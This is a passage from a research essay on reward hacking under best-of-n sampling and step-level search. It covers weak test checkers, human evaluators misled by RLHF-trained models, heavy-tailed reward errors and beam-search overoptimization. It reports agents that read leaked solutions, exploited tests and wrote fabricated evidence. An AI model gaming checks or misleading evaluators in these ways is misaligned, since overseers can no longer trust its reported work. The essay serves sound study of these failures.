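The low rate makes sense for questions with numerical answers, because few faulty calculations end at the right number. Invalid reasoning would reach the right answer much more often on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. A proof checker, by contrast, verifies every step of a formal proof, so an accepted proof does prove the formal statement, though it may be long and hard to read. The study covers one small model on grade-school problems, so it gives little guidance about informal proofs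 in advanced mathematics, where there may be no final number to compare.

### Mistakes and programs that target the checker

All of these outputs exploit a weak checker in that they pass without being right. But a mistake that the tests happen to miss differs from a program that passes because of how it treats the tests. Such a program might compare its input with the known test inputs and return stored answers, or alter the test files.

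Stroebl and colleagues write that weaker models tend to produce solutions that exploit the limits of the tests. All eleven printed programs attempt the task, and none contains stored answers. The wrong contest program also attempts the real problem, but it uses an invalid shortcut. Brown and colleagues judged whether the reasoning was valid but didn't classify the errors by type. A model that sees only the question can't tailor its steps to the answer key unless it has memorized the problem.

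In SWE-Gym the tests were hidden as well, and the confirmed false positives were patches that broke existing behavior. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which shows whether the errors become more common when the model is rewarded for passing. They built stricter tests from some of the counterexamples and ran them on patches from the training runs. On the tasks these tests covered, they rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the original tests, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. It should have risen if the model had been learning to target gaps in the original tests. Adding the stricter tests to the training reward barely changed the model's behavior, which suggests that it had trouble avoiding these errors even when they reduced its reward.

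Best-of-n is very unlikely to find a program that targets hidden tests. To store the answer for a test input of six numbers between 1 and 100, a program would have to contain those numbers in order. A blind guess has a 1 in 10¹² chance of matching them, and drawing 1,000 programs raises the chance to only 1 in 10⁹. The odds are much better if the prompt shows the tests or the model has memorized them from its training data, a possibility Stroebl and colleagues didn't investigate.

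Agents that can read or edit files have even more ways to pass a checker without solving the task. In the earlier study of computer agents, one selected run downloaded a repository and read the solution. Zhang and colleagues also cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task description, as evidence that coding agents sometimes exploit tests. False positives look ordinary when the tests are hidden, but they may not when agents can see the tests, because a program that stores the test answers would be much easier to recognize than a misplaced `int`.

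Tests that give inconsistent results can also accept wrong code, even when the model hasn't seen the tests or written code to special-case them. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, another collection of real software tasks. Two of the problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the set passes on some runs and fails on others. Resampling gives such patches more chances to pass by luck, and the accepted patch may differ from a correct one only in not calling a sorting function.

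## Whether human readers notice

The SWE-Gym audit suggested that experts can often find the error in an accepted patch when asked whether the patch is correct. But the patch may not have looked strange to them before they were asked. Researchers can ask readers which of two answers is better, whether an answer is correct, or whether it looks odd, and these judgments may not match.

In the pencil example, a hurried reader might prefer the long solution that ends in "$18" to the single line that ends in "$8". If asked whether $18 was correct, the same reader would probably do the arithmetic and say no. The reader might still see nothing odd in the response, because it looks like an ordinary worked solution with a mistake. A solution in rhyming couplets would be odd even if it were correct.

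### Human preferences for best-of-n outputs

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured how often people preferred best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts, with n up to 2,048. The base model had 1.3 billion parameters and extra training on human-written summaries. They selected the best summaries using three reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Preference for the summaries selected with ROUGE peaked at a small n and then fell. Preference for those selected with the reward models reached a substantially higher peak at larger n, then declined much more slowly.

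The reward models may have remained reliable partly because the training data for the latest ones included human judgments of summaries that an earlier reward model had picked from as many as 512 candidates. Training on these judgments would teach a reward model to give lower scores to some of the summaries that exploited flaws in its predecessor.

In the same study, labelers comparing two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the one that was more probable under that model 58.7% of the time, as did the reward model of the same size. If that reward model chose between two random summaries, its winners would average about the 47th percentile of surprisal, slightly less surprising than ordinary outputs. The 6.7-billion-parameter model and its reward model agreed 54.5% of the time, which gives the 48th or 49th percentile. These results are limited to short summaries at n =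 2, but the candidates were compared directly and came from the same model.

In a separate evaluation, labelers rated summaries for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality on seven-point scales. Coherence, meaning how easy the summary is to read on its own, is the closest to a rating of oddness. In one post, the writer had forgotten to send in a schedule and so got no shifts that week. A model's summary incorrectly described the writer as "scheduled for the wrong week". The labeler gave it 5 for accuracy, 3 overall and 7 for coherence.

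*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested best-of-n on longer answers. The base model was a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations to search the web and answer questions with references. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The largest n was 64, so the experiment can't show whether preference falls at higher values.

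The reward model that made the selection would rank a best-of-64 winner above a fresh answer 64 times out of 65, or 98.5% of the time. The human figure is much lower, partly because people disagree, and two labelers gave the same verdict on a pair of answers 73% of the time. This disagreement also affects the data used to train reward models. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16 when the preference labels contained 25% noise, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree.

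The 68% preference rate doesn't show how many of the selected outputs looked odd to readers. If 15% were obvious nonsense that lost every comparison and the other 85% won four times out of five, the overall rate would be 68%. It would also be 68% if none looked odd and each had a 68% chance of winning. A fall in preference at high n is also ambiguous, since readers may reject an answer because it is garbled or because they found a mistake in fluent text.

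Readers can make a careful preference judgment and still miss errors. WebGPT's labelers spent about ten minutes on each comparison and checked whether the references supported the claims, but Nakano and colleagues found that they had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

### Recent studies ask similar questions

Some recent evaluations of best-of-n use no human readers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, used two reward models to judge best-of-8 responses to 1,000 prompts.

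Human studies of other optimization methods often ask people which output they prefer. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), ten volunteers chose the better answer based on helpfulness, relevance, correctness and completeness combined. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns reward hacking in image generators, used 30 prompts and a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors.

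*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) asked 15 participants which of two medical answers followed the required format better and reasoned more clearly. Across 150 comparisons, they chose the tested system's answer more than five times as often as the original model's. The paper cites this as evidence that the answers were "less reward-hacked", but a preference for clear, well-formatted reasoning can't establish that.

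The survey in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) is closer to best-of-4, because people acted as the scorer. They read four candidate responses to each of 1,000 prompts and picked the best and the worst. They were more likely to pick responses with the bias under study as best and unbiased ones as worst. So they were not screening out the bias, although the biased responses may also have been better in other ways.

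### Readers who look for errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge whether outputs were correct, and compared those judgments with known solutions. The outputs came from models trained by reinforcement learning (PPO), not from best-of-n sampling.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had access to the passage and three minutes to judge an answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know whether the model produced an output before or after training, and no one saw the same question twice.

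Wen and colleagues started with fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They trained the reading model against two rewards, one from judgments of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

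| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training (%) | Mistaken judgments, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0, then 65.1 | 42.9, then 58.5 |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7, then 70.2 | 40.8, then 48.2 |
| Programming | 29.6, then 47.9 | 31.3, then 45.7 |

The acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Training barely improved correctness. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless.

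The evaluators' comments give some indirect evidence that training made wrong answers look less strange. Before training, arguments for wrong answers sometimes cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fabricated evidence was more convincing.

After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which a programmer might well find odd. But evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

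### What carries over to an unchanged model

The figures from before training apply most directly to best-of-n, because they describe samples from a model that had not yet been optimized against the reward. Evaluators given a few minutes accepted 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers to reading questions and 30% of its wrong programs. An exploit could therefore get past evaluators even if it were no more convincing than an ordinary mistake.

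Selection can also raise the acceptance rate without changing the model. Suppose 30% of the starting model's wrong programs pass the two easiest tests, and evaluators accept 60% of these and 17% of the rest. They then accept about 30% of all wrong programs, which is close to the measured rate. If best-of-n selects with the same two tests, nearly all the wrong programs it selects at large n pass them, and evaluators accept close to 60% of those. The 30% pass rate and the 60% and 17% acceptance rates are invented, but some increase is likely whenever readers use the same simple checks as the scorer.

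*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n makes a trait more common if responses with the trait have a higher average value of uⁿ⁻¹ than responses without it, where u is a response's percentile by score. For example, if a fifth of the base model's responses have a persuasive style and are spread evenly over the top half of scores, best-of-16 raises their share to about 40%. Reward training follows a similar rule with a different weight on the score, so both methods amplify traits that are common among the highest-scoring responses.

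Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as common, but training can increase its frequency by much more. The trained model may have learned ways of arguing or programming that it almost never used before training. Best-of-n would probably change readers' error rates in the same direction, but Wen and colleagues' figures can't be used to predict by how much.

The choice of reward also matters. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. A selected error is therefore most likely to escape notice when the scorer and the reader have the same weakness. If a reward model has a quirk that people don't share, such as scoring a particular misspelling highly, readers are more likely to notice that something is wrong.

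### Drift that readers like

Bold text is a weakness (or a reasonable taste) that reward models and people may share. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The main formatting analysis covers 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models. It predicts each vote with

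log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f

Here β is a model's general popularity, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, measured in standard deviations, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. Because β is included, the estimates don't simply reflect the fact that popular models use more bold text.

One standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, after accounting for headings, lists, code blocks and emoji. For two otherwise equal answers, this corresponds to a 54.3% chance of winning instead of 50%. Also accounting for length, vocabulary and other language measures lowered the increase in odds to 11.0%, or a 52.6% chance. When the analysis included only formatting, the increase in odds was 30.1% in conversations where the user had sent one message before voting and 7.4% in longer ones.

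These are associations, so bold text may win votes by itself, or it may tend to appear in better-organized answers. Zilinskas and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations, but an experiment that added or removed bold text without changing the words could separate them.

Readers who slightly prefer an answer with more bold text are unlikely to report the bold text as strange. Things usually look strange because they are unfamiliar or get in the way, but people often see bold text in chatbot answers and tend to vote for answers that use it. Even an answer at the base model's 90th percentile for bold text can look normal to someone who sees only that answer.

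Readers can like an answer and still find it odd, as the rhyming solution shows. They may also react differently to extreme length or formatting. The analysis assumes a constant effect per standard deviation, but an answer entirely in bold would presumably annoy people. Still, the moderate drift in length and formatting typical of best-of-n is more likely to attract votes than complaints.

### A direct test of oddness

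To find out whether exploits are conspicuous, researchers would have to ask readers about oddness separately from correctness. A suitable experiment could go as follows:

1. Choose prompts with answers that experts can verify, and draw several thousand responses to each from one base model.
2. Run best-of-n at n = 16, 128 and 1,000 on separate batches, and sort the winners into correct ones and exploits.
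3. Add ordinary responses to the same prompts, both correct and wrong, and match all the groups on length.
4. Show each reader one response per prompt, in random order, without mentioning selection.
5. Ask how odd the response looks on a seven-point scale, then give the reader sources, tools and as much time as needed to decide whether it is correct.
6. Ask for the oddness rating again after the check.

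The first oddness rating has to come before the question about correctness, because a reader who has just found an error may call the whole response odd. Blinding should be easier here than in WebGPT's comparison with Reddit answers, because every response comes from the same model. In the WebGPT comparison, differences in style could reveal the source even after the researchers had removed the citations.

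Half of the readers could first read 50 ordinary answers from the base model to other prompts. Their ratings would measure whether a response is odd for this model, while the other readers' ratings would measure whether it is odd to someone unfamiliar with the model. Including a few deliberately scrambled responses would check that readers use the scale properly. Without this check, a lack of differences in the ratings might only mean that readers weren't paying attention.

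If readers call 10% of good winners and 20% of exploits odd, about 200 different responses of each kind are enough to detect the gap with 80% power. Testing three values of n then requires 1,200 winners, and the ordinary responses bring the total to 1,600. With two readers per response and ten minutes per judgment, the work takes about 530 hours. A well-funded group could manage that, since Wen and colleagues' study took 150 hours and WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons took roughly 3,600.

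| Result for the first oddness rating | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Exploits look odder than good winners and ordinary wrong answers | Exploitation leaves visible signs, and readers could help screen for it |
| Exploits look odder than good winners but no odder than ordinary wrong answers | Readers are sensing mistakes in general |
| Exploits and good winners look equally odd, and odder than ordinary answers | Selection for high scores leaves visible signs whether or not the answer is good |
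| No group looks odder than another | Exploits look ordinary to readers |

In the last case, the correctness judgments become the main result. If readers call nearly all the exploits wrong once they have time to check, a full review catches them even though a quick skim doesn't. If readers still accept half of them, more reading time won't help much, and they need better tools or more expertise.

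Comparing readers' oddness ratings across values of n would help test whether the highest-scoring outputs are unusually weird. If readers rate exploits as odder at n = 1,000 than at n = 16, stronger selection is picking stranger text. If the ratings stay flat while exploits become more common, it is picking more mistakes of the same ordinary kind.

A second task could test whether readers recognize selection in a batch. They would see two unlabeled sets of responses to the same prompts, one with 20 winners and the other with 20 ordinary responses, and say which set came from best-of-n. The researchers shouldn't match the sets for length here, because length is one of the clues. If selection shifts one visible feature by half a standard deviation, a reader who knows which feature to compare and judges it perfectly would be right 64% of the time with one response from each set, and 94% of the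 time with all 20. Real readers would do worse, but they might still identify the set of winners even if no single response in it seemed odd to them.

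## Bizarre high-scoring text and the searches that can reach it

Readers would easily notice a response made of random symbols, or one that repeats a word for a whole page. Best-of-n returns such a response only if the base model generates it in one of the n draws and the scorer ranks it above the other draws. Edge instantiation is an informal version of the argument that bizarre responses will win. That argument is mainly about the scorer, while the argument against it is about what the base model generates.

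### Scores that come from one large error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X:

U = V + X

A response can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Which of these is more common among the top scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, or formally if

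e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every a > 0

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. A standard heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is bell-shaped near the center, but the chance of exceeding a large x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x³.

Suppose true quality is standard normal and the error is independent of it. The table shows the average true quality of responses with a given proxy reward, for standard normal errors and for errors from this t distribution.

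| Proxy reward | True quality, normal errors | True quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, the most likely way to score 10 is for quality and error both to be near 5. With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 10 occurs about once in 1,000 responses, while a true quality above 5 occurs only once in 3.5 million, so nearly every response that scores 10 is an ordinary one with a large scoring error. With such errors, the best of 1,000 responses typically scores around 10, and the best of a million around 100.

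Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of responses scoring above a threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.

They also simulated best-of-n with artificial distributions, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the winners' true quality kept rising as n grew. With lognormal or t-distributed errors, it began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose heavy tail gives it infinite variance, selection never noticeably improved true quality.

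These results show when winners are overrated, but an overrated winner isn't necessarily strange. A scorer could make its largest errors on fluent, confident prose. The argument that winners will be bizarre also requires the largest errors to occur on text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. That is plausible, but the theorems don't establish it.

### A large gain in reward at almost no divergence

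According to a second theorem, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, another distribution of outputs can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

To construct it, choose a cutoff t and let f be the base model's probability of scoring above t. Raise this probability to p by making every response above the cutoff more common by the same factor, and make all other responses slightly less common. The divergence is then

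KL = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with the same t distribution and p = 1/t^0.8. The average reward is 0 before the change, and these are the values after it:

| Cutoff t | Share of outputs above the cutoff | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.056 |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |
| 1 billion | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 |

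Outputs above the cutoff become rarer down the table, but their rewards grow faster than their share shrinks. True quality doesn't improve with the reward. Another of the theorems shows that if true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the base model's as the divergence goes to zero.

The third row shows that KL divergence can be small even when some outputs are extreme. Only 16 outputs in a million lie above the cutoff, so someone who reads 1,000 outputs has a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one. Yet these outputs account for practically all the average reward. They are about 14 trillion times as common as under the base model, a log-ratio of 30 nats. But KL divergence averages the log-ratio over all outputs, so they add only 30 × 0.000016, or about 0.0005 nats.

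Best-of-n can't produce this distribution at any practical n, because it never multiplies an output's probability by more than n. The theorem is more relevant to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which has no such limit. But Kwa and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that such models exist, and that whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

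The conclusion reverses if errors are independent of true quality and their tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. In that case, if true quality has no upper limit, its average among responses that score above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. A similar theorem covers reinforcement learning as the KL penalty is relaxed.

Independence matters as much as the tail. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true quality is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality and is never heavy-tailed. But a score of 10 now almost always belongs to a mediocre response, because an error of 9 is far more likely than a true quality of 10. As the threshold rises, average true quality approaches 1 instead of growing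 without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses the better ones need a smaller error to pass the threshold, so they come to dominate.)

A real scorer's errors probably depend on the quality of the response. If a scorer overrates padding, the responses with the largest errors are also the most padded, and the padding makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Another possible explanation they mention is that the reward models in that study had heavy-tailed errors.

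### The rewards of sampled text

To test for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens. They scored the texts with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The rewards looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The Hill estimator, a statistic that should stabilize when a tail is heavy, didn't stabilize.

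They also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. The rewards from a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B were approximately normally distributed. Starling's rewards had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests couldn't determine whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

The result for model-written text is limited evidence against heavy-tailed errors. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal a group of extreme rewards that occurs once in a million outputs, so the result is most informative for n up to a few thousand. The rewards measured are also totals, not errors, although a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total heavy-tailed too. The result covers only one base model and one reward model, with random openings instead of real prompts.

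### Strings found by direct optimization

Kwa and colleagues looked further into the tail by using an optimizer to search directly for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string it found had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of −1,339.7 nats under Llama 2, or about −10.1 nats per token over 133 tokens. A uniform distribution over the model's 32,000-token vocabulary would give −10.4 nats per token, so by this measure the string is close to random noise.

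Best-of-n would need about e^1340, or 10^582, draws to find this string. Any particular long answer is also very improbable, but many other ordinary answers would serve equally well. Best-of-n can't practically find optimized strings unless they are similarly numerous. Even if 10^100 different strings were as probable and scored as highly as this one, finding one of them would take about 10^482 draws.

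Returning the string would also be a poor way to raise the average reward. A system that returned it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the base model would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at an n of about 1.7 million, where the selected outputs would average about five standard deviations above the mean if rewards were normally distributed. The optimizer may have missed strings with much larger rewards.

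### Why best-of-n winners should look ordinary

Best-of-n can only return one of the n samples drawn from the base model. If the base model produces some kind of text with probability p, the chance that at least one sample is of that kind is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n·p. No scorer, however flawed, can select such text more often than that.

This allows a check that doesn't involve the scorer. Suppose someone reads 3,000 base outputs, drawn from the prompts the system will face, and finds none of them bizarre. Then, with 95% confidence, the true share of bizarre outputs is below one in 1,000, so at most 1.6% of best-of-16 winners can be bizarre. At n = 1,000, the same 3,000 outputs give a limit of 63%, so a useful guarantee at large n requires reading far more outputs.

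An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows what can happen without this limit. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a proxy reward that added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how many times "the" appeared in a response of up to 256 tokens. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

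Best-of-n would probably give a much milder result with the same proxy. If each of 256 tokens has a 5% chance of being "the", an average response contains about 13 and a best-of-1,000 winner about 24. The winner might be clumsy but would still be readable. This estimate would be wrong if the base model sometimes got stuck repeating "the", as small models are prone to do. Best-of-n would then return a response full of "the" whenever the samples included one.

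### The limits of this argument

Text can look ordinary and still be wrong or harmful. The faulty programs that passed weak tests looked like normal work, and a fluent medical answer can recommend a dangerous dose. Beirami and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that use best-of-n for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce responses its developers trained it to refuse. A model's ordinary range can therefore include text its developers consider unsafe.

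The total number of draws can also be far larger than n. A service that answers a million prompts a day with best-of-1,000 generates a billion candidates daily. If one candidate in a billion is bizarre and the scorer always ranks such text first, about one user a day will receive it. That is a negligible share of the answers, but it may matter if the text is harmful.

### Selecting block by block

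The factor-of-n limit applies to a single selection among complete responses, but some methods select many times before the response is finished. In blockwise best-of-n, the model generates n versions of the next block of tokens, the system keeps the highest-scoring one, and the model continues from there.

In an appendix, Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) × [log n − (n − 1)/n]

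The proof works because a response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its blocks, each given the text before it. For 20 blocks at n = 16, the bound is 20 × 1.835, or about 36.7 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10^16 complete responses to reach that divergence in a single selection, while the blockwise method generates as much text as 16 complete responses.

Like the formula for ordinary best-of-n, the bound is loose when drafts often repeat, which is common for very short blocks.

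Each block can look ordinary even when the whole response doesn't. Suppose each of 20 paragraphs has a 5% chance of being empty filler, and the scorer rates filler higher. An unselected response has one filler paragraph on average, and best-of-16 over complete responses raises that to about three. Blockwise selection picks filler whenever any of a paragraph's 16 drafts is filler, which happens 56% of the time, so the average response has about 11 filler paragraphs. The base model would write 11 or more only once in about two billion responses. Repeated selection therefore weakens the argument that winners look ordinary, because it limits only how unusual each individual block can be.

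### Odd text from step-by-step search

In mathematics, the blocks are usually reasoning steps, and the scorer is a process reward model, a verifier trained to judge partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a common version called step-level beam search. The model drafts K partial solutions, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b highest-scoring ones. The model then writes K/b continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished.

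Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search with best-of-n using the same verifier. Their version of best-of-n adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. With few samples, beam search was much more accurate. As the budget approached 256 samples, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse. On easy questions, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, a sign of overoptimization that best-of-n did not show.

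The search found some plainly odd solutions, including some that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that had only one or two steps. In one printed example, the question is how many daps equal 42 baps, given the exchange rates between daps, yaps and baps. The solution correctly reaches 40, and its step scores rise from 0.21 to 0.92. It then continues with "And we're done!", a statement that this is the final answer, a blank step, the answer again, and "And we're done!" again. Most of these extra steps score about 0.9.

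Such steps probably survive because the verifier estimates whether a partial solution will turn out to be correct, and an empty remark after a correct answer should do little to lower that estimate. The result is strange to read but not an exploiting output, because the answer is right.

Another printed solution, to a problem about a geometric series, includes an irrelevant remark that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The remark is also false, since 255/512 is 0.498046875. It scored only 0.10, about the same as the steps around it, so it was probably kept because the alternatives scored no better.

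These examples don't show how much of the oddness came from the search. In one attempt, a related model in the same paper, fine-tuned to revise its own answers, repeated a single term of a sum more than a hundred times with no verifier choosing its steps. To measure the effect of search, a researcher could count empty and repeated steps in ordinary solutions, best-of-n winners and beam-search winners for the same questions.

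### When more search helps and when it hurts

More recent experiments show that the effect of step-by-step search depends heavily on the scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions. At each step, a search of width 4 kept the best four of 16 partial solutions. The scorer was either a trained process reward model or the generating model's own perplexity, with low perplexity counting as good.

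| Model | Change in accuracy at width 4, trained verifier (points) | Change at width 4, perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +8.9 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.2 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.4 | about 0 |

The gains with the trained verifier show that repeated selection can help at small widths. The losses with perplexity are less certain; for Llama, the drop is only about 1.5 standard errors.

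Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a model in which one candidate is correct and n − 1 are wrong. If the correct one is better by Δ, and every score has normal noise with standard deviation σ, the best wrong candidate should start to outscore the correct one at roughly

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

When Δ is 2.33 times σ, this is about 16. Light-tailed noise is therefore enough to make the top-scoring candidate more likely wrong than right. But the correct candidate is still selected more often than the 1/n expected from a random choice, so the noise doesn't make selection worse than no selection, contrary to the paper's claim. For selection to reduce accuracy, the scorer has to favor wrong steps systematically. Perplexity might do so by favoring repetitive text.

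Mistakes can also accumulate over a long solution. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze the risk that a search discards every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, a loss they treat as permanent. If the risk is 5% at each step, a 20-step search avoids the loss only 36% of the time. They cite earlier experiments in which guided tree search did worse than best-of-n, and the gap grew with depth.

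The remedy is to penalize the search for keeping partial solutions that are too similar, so that it doesn't keep only one group of overrated solutions. Similarity is measured with an internal representation, such as the verifier's last hidden state. The method improved on ordinary guided search by an average of 17% to 35%, which suggests that ordinary search had been discarding useful alternatives.

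A better verifier may not remove the problem entirely. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search does much worse than a suitable sampling method even though the scores of partial responses contain no estimation error. For responses of H steps, the search fails at every beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), which is more than 500,000 when H is 40. By the halfway point, it has discarded every response that began with one particular first step.
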